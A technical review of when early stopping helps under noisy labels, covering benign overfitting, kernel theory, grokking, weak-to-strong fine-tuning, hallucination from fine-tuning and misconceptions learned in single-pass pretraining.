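A narrow window for early stopping matters less if training past it does no harm. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, call overfitting benign if validation performance does not drop while the network fits more of its training data. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 until it fitted every label, and its validation performance did not drop. But a 50-layer network on ImageNet, trained for 500 epochs instead of the usual 90, performed best in the middle of training.

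Wen and colleagues propose that label errors and the number of parameters per image together caused the difference. Both networks have roughly ten million parameters, but ImageNet has more than a million images and CIFAR-10 only 50,000. ImageNet is also known to contain wrong labels and images that fit several labels. When they changed 10% to 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, validation accuracy also rose and then fell sharply.

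They also proved a version of this for a linear classifier with $r$ parameters per training example. With correct labels, its error after full training vanishes as the dataset grows. If a share $\rho$ of the labels is flipped, the error after full training stays above

$$\min\left\{0.023,\ \frac{\rho}{c\,r}\,e^{-c\,r/\rho}\right\}$$

for some constant $c$, while a checkpoint from the first pass through the data still has vanishing error. The bound shrinks as $r$ grows. A shrinking lower bound does not prove that the error itself shrinks, so the researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. They made a 16-layer network up to four times as wide. The best accuracy during training hardly changed, but the final accuracy rose with width. Early stopping had less to gain in the wider networks because training to the end did less damage.

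In some of these runs, accuracy fell and then recovered as the network fit the last labels, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. An engineer who stops training after a few epochs without improvement would never see the recovery. A similar curve appears when model size varies and training always runs to the end. Liu and Lu found that test error rose as their networks approached the size just large enough to fit every answer, then fell again beyond it. Stronger weight decay moved this peak to larger networks because it limits how much a network of a given size can fit.

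### Cats, dogs and randomly labeled automobiles

In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová ask whether large networks need early stopping at all. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, using 2,800 images of each. They also added 1,400 images of automobiles, each labeled "cat" or "dog" at random. A network can fit those labels only by memorizing them. The networks had about 1, 10 or 100 parameters per training image. They trained each one for 1,500 epochs and measured its accuracy on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs.

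As the earlier sections would predict, test error in small and shallow networks fell, then rose as they fitted the automobiles. In the larger networks with at least four layers, it essentially did not rise. These networks did best after they had learned the random labels of all 1,400 automobiles, and further training did little harm.

Automobiles are an easy case because the test set contains none. A network could memorize the automobile labels separately, without changing its predictions for cats and dogs. So the researchers repeated the experiment with random labels on 1,400 additional images of cats and dogs. With 10 or 100 parameters per image, the deeper networks again reached their best accuracy after fitting all the random labels, although some then lost a visible amount of accuracy. With a more common training recipe, including randomly shifted and mirrored images, five architectures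 of about 2.7 million parameters each stayed close to their best accuracy until the end of training.

A coin toss gives a cat the right label half of the time, so only about 10% of the labels in this second experiment were wrong. The researchers varied the share of random labels up to 80%, but with automobiles. In those runs, a 16-layer network always ended near its best accuracy, though that best accuracy changed with the share of random labels.

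From these experiments, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová propose that large, deep image classifiers with competitive accuracy do not benefit from early stopping, even when many labels are random. Wen and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with a claim this broad. Their 18-layer network had about 200 parameters per image, more than any network in the main cat-and-dog experiment, and it still lost accuracy when 10% of the labels were wrong. The pretrained networks that Jiang and colleagues tested on Mini-ImageNet also lost accuracy late in training with symmetric errors. Both experiments had many classes instead of two, and the training recipes also differed. Until someone varies these factors separately, size and depth alone are not a safe reason to skip early stopping.

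### A threshold for when stopping helps

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also worked out exactly when stopping helps in a simpler model, in which the kernel that measures similarity between inputs stays fixed. The inputs are random points in a space with many dimensions. A share $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels follows a linear rule, +1 on one side of a plane and −1 on the other, and the remaining share $\varepsilon$ is random. With many inputs and dimensions, the kernel matrix behaves like

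$$K \approx \mu_1^2\, C + \mu_\star^2\, I,$$

where $C$ contains the overlaps between inputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term lets examples reinforce one another, so the model learns the rule through it. The second adds to each example's similarity with itself only. It lets the model fit a single label with almost no effect on new inputs, like the individual directions in the earlier example with 3s and 8s.

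Only the ratio of the two strengths matters for whether stopping helps. The researchers express it as an angle $\gamma$ with $\tan\gamma = \mu_1/\mu_\star$. A large angle means that the shared part dominates. Their threshold can be written as

$$\sin\gamma_c(\varepsilon) = (1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{2/\pi}.$$

If $\gamma$ is at or below $\gamma_c(\varepsilon)$, the test error keeps falling until the model fits every label exactly. If $\gamma$ is larger, the error reaches its minimum earlier and then rises.

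| Share of random labels $\varepsilon$ | Early stopping helps if $\gamma$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9° |
| 20% | 39.7° |
| 26.3% | 36.0° |
| 40% | 28.6° |
| 80% | 9.2° |

The reason for the threshold lies in how the kernel treats weak patterns in the data. Suppose a pattern has the eigenvalue $s$ in the matrix $C$. After a training time $\tau$, measured in suitable units, its contribution to predictions on new inputs is proportional to

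$$\frac{s}{s+b}\left(1-e^{-\tau(s+b)}\right), \qquad b = \frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2}.$$

The fraction $s/(s+b)$ suppresses patterns with small $s$, which random labels distort most. Ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large weights, has a fraction of the same form, with $b$ as the strength of the penalty, so the kernel has a penalty built in. Stopping early suppresses patterns with small $s$ further through the factor in parentheses. This helps only if the built-in penalty is too small for the amount of noise.

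For $\gamma = \pi/5$, or 36°, early stopping helps only if more than about 26% of the labels are random, meaning that more than about 13% are wrong. Above that threshold, early stopping lowers test error by only a few tenths of a percentage point. The number of training examples affects the size of this benefit but not the threshold.

A kernel that needs no early stopping can still be a poor one. Below the threshold, the built-in penalty is too strong, so the final error is higher than it could be. A kernel exactly at the threshold, trained until it fits every label, has the lowest error of any kernel in the family at any training time. Above the threshold, ridge regression with the right penalty matches that optimum, but early stopping only comes close. The researchers also trained kernels of different widths on the cats, dogs and automobiles. Some needed early stopping, and those that didn't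 were not always the most accurate.

The theory shows that a model can fit random labels and still reach the best possible accuracy. It does not explain why deep networks seem to do this, because its kernel, or measure of similarity, is fixed in advance, while a deep network learns its own. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open which aspects of depth, size and feature learning are responsible. Earlier analyses by Han and colleagues and by Montanari and Urbani found that late training harmed networks that learn features, but those networks were shallow.

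### A correct rule underneath the memorized errors

Modular arithmetic offers a closer look at how a network can fit wrong answers and still know the rule. For a network whose neurons square their input, mathematicians have an exact solution. Each neuron has one weight for every possible first number $a$, second number $b$ and answer $c$, and these weights follow three waves of the same frequency $\omega$:

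$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\omega a}{113}+\varphi_a\right),\quad \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\omega b}{113}+\varphi_b\right),\quad \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\omega c}{113}+\varphi_c\right), \qquad \varphi_a+\varphi_b=\varphi_c.$$

Squaring the sum of the first two waves produces their product. Multiplying by the third then gives a term proportional to $\cos(2\pi\omega(a+b-c)/113)$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer. The other terms cancel when the network adds up many neurons.

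Liu and Lu found nearly the same waves in networks with a more common type of neuron, even after training on wrong answers. At 80% noise, they recovered near-perfect accuracy by keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron, which removed most of the memorized errors. In a transformer trained on noisy sums, keeping the 20 strongest frequencies in the output layer raised accuracy on new sums from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut agreement with the wrong answers from 100% to 36.8%.

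This filter works only because the researchers knew what form the rule would take, which is rarely possible in practical tasks. When they instead kept the neurons that seemed most important, without assuming that the rule was made of waves, accuracy improved much less. The rule was spread across the network and mixed with the memorized errors.

Du and colleagues found a similar mixture in their addition model. When it read a mislabeled sum after training, its second layer still pointed to the correct first digit about half the time, and to the memorized wrong digit about 10% of the time. By the third layer, the wrong digit had almost completely replaced the correct one. The same happened in a model with 500 million parameters. By the end of training, the small model fitted nearly all the errors and answered nearly all new sums correctly. Stopping at step 4,000 would have kept it from repeating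 the wrong answers in its training set, but would hardly have improved its accuracy on new sums.

In the experiments of Liu and Lu, stopping before the networks had memorized the wrong answers would have ended training before they learned the rule. The networks quickly reached 100% agreement with the training answers, including the wrong ones, but accuracy on new sums rose substantially only much later. Researchers first observed this delayed generalization, called grokking, with correct labels. Here it occurred despite the errors, and sooner when there were fewer of them. With two of the three optimizers, stronger weight decay also tended to make it happen sooner.

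### From small networks to frontier models

The finding that larger models memorize faster is the easiest to extend to the largest current models. It held for language models up to 13 billion parameters and for random sequences. A frontier model will probably memorize a repeated wrong label after fewer exposures than a small model would.

It is less certain that the memorized errors will be harmless. The image networks in these experiments had at most about ten million parameters, and the largest model trained on wrong sums had 500 million. Even where accuracy on new inputs did not suffer, the models repeated the errors on the training inputs that carried them. This may not matter for a classifier of new photographs, but users often ask a language model about people and events described in its training data. If the model has memorized a false date of birth, it can give that date to everyone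 who asks, even if it answers other questions well.

These results on harmless memorization do not extend to systematic errors. A large model can store each random error as an exception that hardly affects other inputs, but a systematic error affects every input with the feature that triggers it. The kernel model would learn wrong labels that depend on a linear feature of the input through the shared term $\mu_1^2 C$, which it also uses to learn the rule. In Krestnikov's experiments, the closest test of scale with consistent errors, language models with up to 3 billion parameters preferred correct solutions over ones that followed a consistent false rule no more often than chance.

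Looking inside the network would not help either. If every answer in the modular arithmetic task were one too high, the network could fit them all using the same waves with slightly shifted phases. Keeping only the strongest frequency would then recover the false rule almost perfectly.

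## Fine-tuning a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

When a small language model labels the training data for a much larger one, many of its mistakes will be systematic, so the larger model could learn them as a pattern. But pretraining on large amounts of text has already taught the larger model much of what the task requires, and fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on labeled examples, may only have to draw this knowledge out. Early stopping can help if the larger model learns which task is intended before it learns to reproduce the small model's mistakes.

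### The weak-to-strong experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this setting in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for a future problem in which people have to supervise models whose work they cannot fully check. In place of a human supervisor, they used a small model, which they fine-tuned on correct labels and then had label new examples. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to get a ceiling for the student's performance.

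The performance gap recovered, or PGR, measures how far the student gets from its supervisor's accuracy toward this ceiling:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

With a supervisor accuracy of 70%, a student accuracy of 78% and a ceiling of 90%, the PGR is 8/20, or 40%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

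The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Students did better than their supervisors in nearly every setting. On 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. In reward modeling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

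Students also quickly picked up their supervisors' errors. In reward modeling, which used a single pass through the data, the accuracy of students much larger than their supervisors often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the pass. When supervisor and student were closer in size, accuracy typically rose until the end. The larger students were learning errors that carried over to new examples, as systematic errors do. Memorizing individual examples cannot explain the decline, because the students had not yet seen any example twice.

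### What stopping early gained

Burns and colleagues measured how much a perfectly timed stop would have helped by choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on correct labels. They call this cheating, because nobody would have those labels in the situation the experiment imitates. In reward modeling, the perfect stop raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points. On the language tasks, it raised the PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping according to the supervisor's labels. In the example above, the student would reach 81% with a perfect stop, 79% with a stop based on the supervisor's labels and 78% without stopping. The true gains may be slightly smaller, because picking the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overstate accuracy.

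Two-thirds of the benefit on the language tasks therefore depended on labels that would be unavailable. In reward modeling, most of the gap remained even when training stopped at the best moment. The PGR rose to between 30% and 40% when the researchers first trained the student to produce the chatbot responses, without using the preferences between them, and then stopped the fine-tuning on weak labels at the best moment.

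A change to the training loss did more for the language tasks than stopping. It replaces the supervisor's probability for "yes" with the target

$$(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{supervisor}} + \alpha\,\hat{p}_{\text{student}},$$

where $\hat{p}_{\text{student}}$ is 1 if the student currently favors "yes" and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the right answer is "yes", the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.2 and the student favors it. The target is then $0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.8$, so the student trains toward the right answer in spite of the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Like early-learning regularization, this method depends on the student being right early. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a different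 approach, which uses the supervisor's internal activations to predict which of its labels are correct and trains the student only on those.

The students retained information about the correct labels even after fitting the supervisor's errors. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a simple linear classifier on the model's internal activations. It reached 72% accuracy with the original model and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned entirely on correct labels. The networks that had learned to label whales as fish also retained information about the correct labels.

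### Why a stopped student can beat its supervisor

A student can outperform its supervisor even without pretraining. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. The supervisor learns from correct targets and does as well as its limited number of neurons allows. The student has many more neurons, starts with an output of zero and trains on the supervisor's predictions for an unlimited supply of inputs.

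The student's kernel again splits learning into independent directions. Each direction is now a pattern over all possible inputs instead of a list of training examples. If the direction $i$ has the eigenvalue $\psi_i$, the student has learned

$$\text{student}_i(t) = (1 - e^{-\psi_i t})\,\text{supervisor}_i$$

after a training time $t$. Without a stop, it ends up as an exact copy of its supervisor.

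To see what an early stop can save, let the correct function have a mean square of 1 and lie along one fast direction, and let $L$ be the supervisor's mean squared error. The supervisor is the best approximation that its neurons can produce, so its error is perpendicular to its output. It follows that it reproduces the correct function at a strength of only $1-L$, and that its error has two parts:

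$$L = L^2 + L(1-L).$$

The part $L^2$ comes from this reduced strength. The much larger part $L(1-L)$ comes from unwanted patterns, because a small set of random neurons cannot produce the correct function without also producing them. Most of these patterns are complicated functions with small eigenvalues for the wide student, so it learns them late.

The table shows the student's error for $L = 0.1$, with an eigenvalue of 10 for the correct function and 0.1 for the unwanted patterns.

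| Training time $t$ | Error from not matching the correct function | Error from unwanted patterns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.186 | 0.000 | 0.186 |
| 0.75 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| 30 | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.091 |
| No stop | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

When training stops at the best moment, the student's error is about 0.01, the square of its supervisor's error. Medvedev and colleagues proved that a student in their setting cannot do much better. The student can filter out the unwanted patterns, but it can't detect that the supervisor's version of the correct function is too weak.

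*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives formulas for the supervisor's and student's errors at every stopping time. When the correct function has a single level of complexity, stopping at the right time brings the student's error down to the square of the supervisor's, up to a constant factor. For the common ReLU type of neuron, this result relies on an approximation that is supported by the paper's simulations but not proven.

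In their analysis, a supervisor with $d$ input dimensions needs more than about $d^k$ neurons to learn a function of degree $k$, and a student cannot recover what its supervisor has failed to represent. When a function combines several degrees, the student also needs roughly $d$ times longer for each additional degree. Training long enough to learn the complicated part of the function makes the student fit more of the supervisor's errors, while stopping earlier misses that part altogether. The student may still improve on its supervisor, but by less than the square. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a separate student for each language task, whereas a general assistant has to learn many tasks at once, and the best stopping time could differ between them.

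### Students that learn their own features

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a student that learns features during training. In its model, an input contains an easy feature, a hard feature or both, and the supervisor can use only the easy one. The supervisor correctly labels inputs that contain both features, so the student can learn the hard feature from them. On inputs with only the hard feature, the supervisor is right half the time.

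In a simulation, 30% of the inputs had both features and another 30% had only the hard one. About a quarter of the labels on inputs with the hard feature were therefore wrong, which left correct labels in a clear majority. The supervisor's accuracy was 85%. The outcome for the student depended on the number of training examples:

- With 75 examples, the student fitted all the labels and did about as well as its supervisor.
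- With 2,000 examples, it ended up better than its supervisor without stopping early.
- With 20,000 examples, it became almost perfect early in training, then got worse as it fitted the wrong labels.

For the case with abundant data, Oh and colleagues proved that at some point in training the student gives the true class for every training example, including the mislabeled ones. They observed the later decline in experiments but did not prove it. The case with 2,000 examples is a form of benign overfitting. Wu and Sahai also proved, in a simplified model where the supervisor is barely better than chance, that students can outperform their supervisors after fitting every label. Early stopping is therefore one way for a student to surpass its supervisor, but it is not always necessary.

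These favorable results depend on the supervisor guessing when an input has only the hard feature, because its mistakes on those inputs then largely cancel, whereas consistent mistakes would not. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues that a briefly fine-tuned model combines the original model's errors with the supervisor's, and that more data of the same kind does not generally make it converge to the correct function.

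### New facts are slow to learn, whether true or false

Fine-tuning can also make a language model hallucinate, giving false answers to questions it could previously answer. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that early stopping reduces this. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 6,142 factual questions, such as where a person was born, and varied how many of the facts were new to the model. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts. Known facts ranged from highly known, which the model got right whenever it gave its most likely answer, to weakly known.

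The model fitted unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on separate questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had fitted most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the model had fitted everything, and the unknown facts had done considerable damage:

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known facts, early stop | Highly known facts, 50 epochs |
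|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes answered correctly before | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The test questions were about different people and places than the training questions, so the model had not simply overwritten the answers. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that it had learned to give answers it had no basis for. Fitting unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of questions absent from the training set. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) later reported that newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts, which could contribute to the same problem.

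All the labels in this experiment were true. The model learned facts it didn't know more slowly than facts it knew, so stopping early also kept it from learning correct new information. How quickly a model learns false labels probably also depends on what it already knows. A false answer that contradicts something the model knows well should be slow to learn, and early stopping should help against it. If the model knows nothing about the question, a false answer and a true one are equally new to it. If the supervisor's error matches a misconception the model already has, the model will fit the error at once and may be slow to learn a correct label. Gekhman and colleagues did not test these predictions about false labels. They avoided invented facts, which might behave differently from real ones, and they used only one model.

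They also tested an alternative to early stopping. In a training set where the model didn't know half of the facts, they replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of the test questions after an early stop and 56% after 50 epochs. In both cases, 61.8% of its answers were correct. With the original labels, it answered every question, and its accuracy fell from 43.0% after an early stop to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Changing the labels made the stopping point matter less and greatly reduced false answers, but the model also answered fewer questions correctly, about 36% of the total after an early stop.

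### Does pretraining widen the gap?

Pretraining makes the task quicker to learn. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 154 pretraining checkpoints from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. They fine-tuned each checkpoint as a student to judge which responses were more helpful or more harmless, using labels from a supervisor model with about one billion parameters. Students from the earliest checkpoints did worse than their supervisors. Students from later checkpoints did better than their supervisors, though the improvement eventually leveled off. Students also did better when a linear classifier could more easily extract the right answer from the checkpoint's internal activations.

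A simulation by Yao and colleagues shows how pretraining could affect the stopping window. They trained a simple model from starting points at different distances from the correct solution, with a closer start representing better pretraining. When the model started too far away, it never surpassed its supervisor, so there was no useful stopping window. When it started close enough, its error quickly fell below the supervisor's, leveled off, and then slowly rose back toward it.

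The experiments with real language models don't show whether the window keeps growing, because they used a single pass through the data and reported accuracy only at the end. They also trained just a linear output layer on a frozen model. Such a student can copy only errors that its existing features can express, while ordinary fine-tuning could develop new features for imitating the supervisor.

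How much a student inherits depends on what it can represent, and this can work for or against it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a student that fits the closest function its fixed features allow, as measured by squared error. Let $f$ be the correct function, $e$ the supervisor's error, and $Qf$ and $Qe$ the parts of each that the student's features cannot express. The student's improvement over its supervisor is

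$$\|Qe\|^2 - \|Qf\|^2.$$

Better pretraining lets the student express more of the correct function, which shrinks the second term. It may also let the student express more of the supervisor's errors, which shrinks the first term. A student whose features could express everything would have no advantage over its supervisor unless training stopped early. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) similarly finds that students inherit less of their supervisors' error when the two represent the relevant features differently.

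Predictions on unlabeled data cannot show which effect is larger. Li and Cai constructed two cases in which the supervisor makes the same predictions on every input, and so does the student. The correct function differs between the cases, so the student's mean squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in one case and 3 lower in the other. A few correct labels are needed to tell the cases apart.

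The results of Burns and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models find a small model's errors hard to imitate. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity and trained without early stopping. Accuracy fell during training mainly when the student was much larger than its supervisor. These findings are compatible because a student that becomes much more accurate than its supervisor can lose more accuracy by imitating it, yet still repeat fewer of its mistakes at the end of training than a smaller student does.

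Strong models may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues warn that models trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes. The student models in their experiments had no comparable training in predicting small models. In preliminary experiments with artificial errors, students outperformed their supervisors by less when the errors were easier to imitate. Pretraining can also speed up the learning of systematic errors in image labels, as it did with the mislabeled whales.

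Pretraining probably widens the gap between how fast a strong model learns correct answers and how fast it learns errors peculiar to a small model, but it may narrow the gap for misconceptions common in the pretraining text. This could be tested directly by fine-tuning checkpoints from one pretraining run on labels with both kinds of error, and tracking how soon each checkpoint gives the correct answer and how soon it gives the supervisor's wrong answer.

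## Pretraining in which each example is seen once

Language models pick up misconceptions because their pretraining text contains them. At each position in the text, the label is the next token, so a web page that names Sydney as the capital of Australia supplies a wrong label after the words "The capital of Australia is". The earlier experiments trained networks on the same wrong labels many times, 200 times for MNIST, but pretraining usually goes through most of the text only once. Training on a wrong label once moves the model only slightly toward it, so the late phase in which networks fit individual errors is largely absent. The model instead learns how often each answer occurs, including the wrong ones.

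### What a single pass converges to

Suppose a model keeps receiving fresh examples from the same source. For an input $x$, let $q_k$ be the probability that the source supplies the label $k$, right or wrong, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives to $k$. Language models train on the log loss, which is $-\log p_k$ when the label is $k$. Its average over everything the source could supply is

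$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k \;=\; -\sum_k q_k \log q_k \;+\; \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the model. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if $p_k = q_k$ for every label. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the noisy labels:

$$p_k = P(\tilde{y} = k \mid x).$$

Training that repeats a finite dataset instead minimizes the average loss over the stored examples. If an input occurs once in that dataset, its loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded label a probability of 1, even if the label is wrong. In the earlier two-class calculation with 20% wrong labels, the network began to fit individual errors once it reached a probability of 0.8, whereas training on fresh examples ends at that probability.

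When 20% of digit labels have symmetric errors, the best possible model assigns 80% probability to the correct digit and 2.2% to each wrong one. Its most likely answer is always correct. But if it samples answers from these probabilities, as language models often do, 20% of them are wrong.

Suppose that 60% of the pages that name Australia's capital give Sydney and 40% give Canberra. The best possible model of this text assigns Sydney a probability of 60%, so its most likely answer is wrong.

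After training, an engineer can reduce the effect of random errors by sampling at a lower temperature, which sharpens the probabilities. Squaring every probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1 cuts the share of wrong digits from 20% to 0.7%. The same operation raises the probability of Sydney from 60% to 69%.

Stopping sooner doesn't help in either case. To see why, suppose training directly adjusts the model's raw outputs for one question, so that the output for answer $k$ changes at the rate $q_k - p_k$. The model starts with equal probabilities for the ten digits, or for Sydney and Canberra.

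| Training time | Wrong digits when sampling, 20% random errors | Probability of Sydney, 60% of pages wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 81% | 54% |
| 3 | 59% | 58% |
| 10 | 27% | 60% |
| 30 | 20% | 60% |

When the errors are random, the share of wrong answers keeps falling during training, so every earlier checkpoint is worse. The misconception makes Sydney more probable than the correct answer from the first step, and further training widens the gap, so an earlier checkpoint is only closer to giving the two answers equal probability.

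This calculation treats each question in isolation. A real model might favor Canberra for a while because of other things it has learned, and stopping during that time would preserve the correct answer. But a pretraining run covers a huge number of questions, and stopping at the right time for one would be too early for many others.

### How engineers set the length of a run

Pretraining normally ends when the model has used up a planned budget of computation and data. According to Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, the formulas that guide this planning come from single-pass training with plentiful data. The most common one predicts the loss of a model with $N$ parameters after $D$ training tokens:

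$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

All the constants are positive, so each additional token lowers the predicted loss and there is no minimum at which to stop. The term $E$ is the loss that no amount of training removes. It includes the unpredictability that random errors add to the text.

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, and a common rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, $10^{21}$ operations is enough to train a model with 2.9 billion parameters on 58 billion tokens. Engineers plan the learning rate around the intended length of the run, lowering it toward the end, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is not equivalent to the final model of a shorter run. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained a separate model for each run length because comparing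 intermediate checkpoints can be misleading.

### What a model retains from one exposure

Large models have far too little capacity to store every error in their pretraining text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers on random sequences until they could store no more, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, higher than the 0.5 to 1 bit that Nguyen and colleagues measured with a different training setup. Even at 3.6 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens can store only about 0.002 bits per token, whereas the wrong labels in the earlier MNIST example needed about 1.4 bits per digit.

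Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text with all duplicates removed. As the dataset grew, the share of training passages that a model could continue word for word fell until it matched the share for unseen passages, so the remaining correct continuations came from ordinary prediction rather than recall. From their measurements, they predict that once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, comparing losses cannot reveal whether an average passage was in its training data.

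Random noise in pretraining text does little harm. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), Ru, Xie and colleagues added sequences of random tokens to about 8 billion tokens of web text and trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% when 5% of the data was noise, and by about 1% when 20% was. As training continued, the loss on clean text kept falling, while the loss on the noise fell very slowly.

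Their stated settings imply that these runs made 20 to 25 passes over the data rather than one, which makes it more striking that the model fitted the noise so slowly. The model's limited capacity explains much of this. With 5% noise, the data contained about 400 million random tokens, which would take about 6 billion bits to store. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store less than a tenth of that.

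But gibberish is an easy kind of noise to handle, because it came in separate sequences. A model could learn to predict random tokens only after other random tokens, without changing its predictions for ordinary text. A false statement in a normal sentence does change those predictions. Noise can also do damage that doesn't show up in the loss. When the researchers drew the noise from a narrower range of tokens, the loss on clean text was lower than with the original noise, but average accuracy on four text classification tasks was 1.4 points below that of a model trained without noise.

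A model can still retain something from a text it sees only once. For *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, into which they had inserted selected texts between 0 and 256 times. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, inserting test questions once was enough to raise accuracy on them in three of the test sets. Other texts, such as Wikipedia passages, needed more copies. In the 8-billion-parameter model, memorization of these passages showed up in the loss at 4 copies and in word-for-word recall only at 16.

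The traces fade if training continues on other text. When the researchers inserted the texts only during the first quarter of a run, the final model had not memorized them. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them over the whole run. Further training on fresh text can therefore remove a memorized error, although repeating the text that contains the error strengthens it. Stopping soon after the model trains on an error would preserve it.

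### Which facts a model learns first

An early stop would also keep the model from learning many true facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people and tested them on new wordings, so that the models could not succeed by repeating sentences. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Performance then plateaued for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The models learned facts about individuals only after this plateau, and at the same time they began to give confident false answers about people who were not in the data.

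Some facts occur far more often than others in real pretraining text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact occurs strongly predicts whether a model can recall it, and that this relationship appears early in training. Models continue to learn and forget facts until the end of training. In *LMEnt* (2025), the share of newly encountered facts that a model learned was highest in the last 20,000 steps.

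Popular misconceptions are frequent by definition, so a model probably learns them before it learns most obscure facts. Stopping training early enough to avoid the misconceptions would also leave the model without much of the correct knowledge that makes it useful.

Some false answers would remain even if the training text contained no errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the rate of false answers about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to answer at least about 20% of birthday questions falsely. The bound assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match actual frequencies. Pretraining tends to produce calibration because a miscalibrated model could lower its log loss by rescaling its probabilities.

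### Falsehoods that many sources share

Krestnikov's largest models trained for only 0.44 epochs and showed no preference for correct solutions over an equally common false rule. They are therefore a fairly direct test of what models learn about consistent errors in a single pass, and the result matches the derivation. The derivation does not explain the models' modest preference for correct solutions over random errors, and Krestnikov could not establish its cause.

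When the false rule was more common than the true one, smaller models usually preferred the false solution, doing so in 90% of pairs when false solutions made up 80% of the data. A similar experiment on Wikipedia replaced names consistently, for instance changing every "France" to "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the true version in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

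The best-known evidence from real text is older. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which cover subjects such as health, law and finance and which some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. They tested several models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. The best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. They considered this unsurprising if models learn false answers from their training text, since a larger model can imitate that text more closely.

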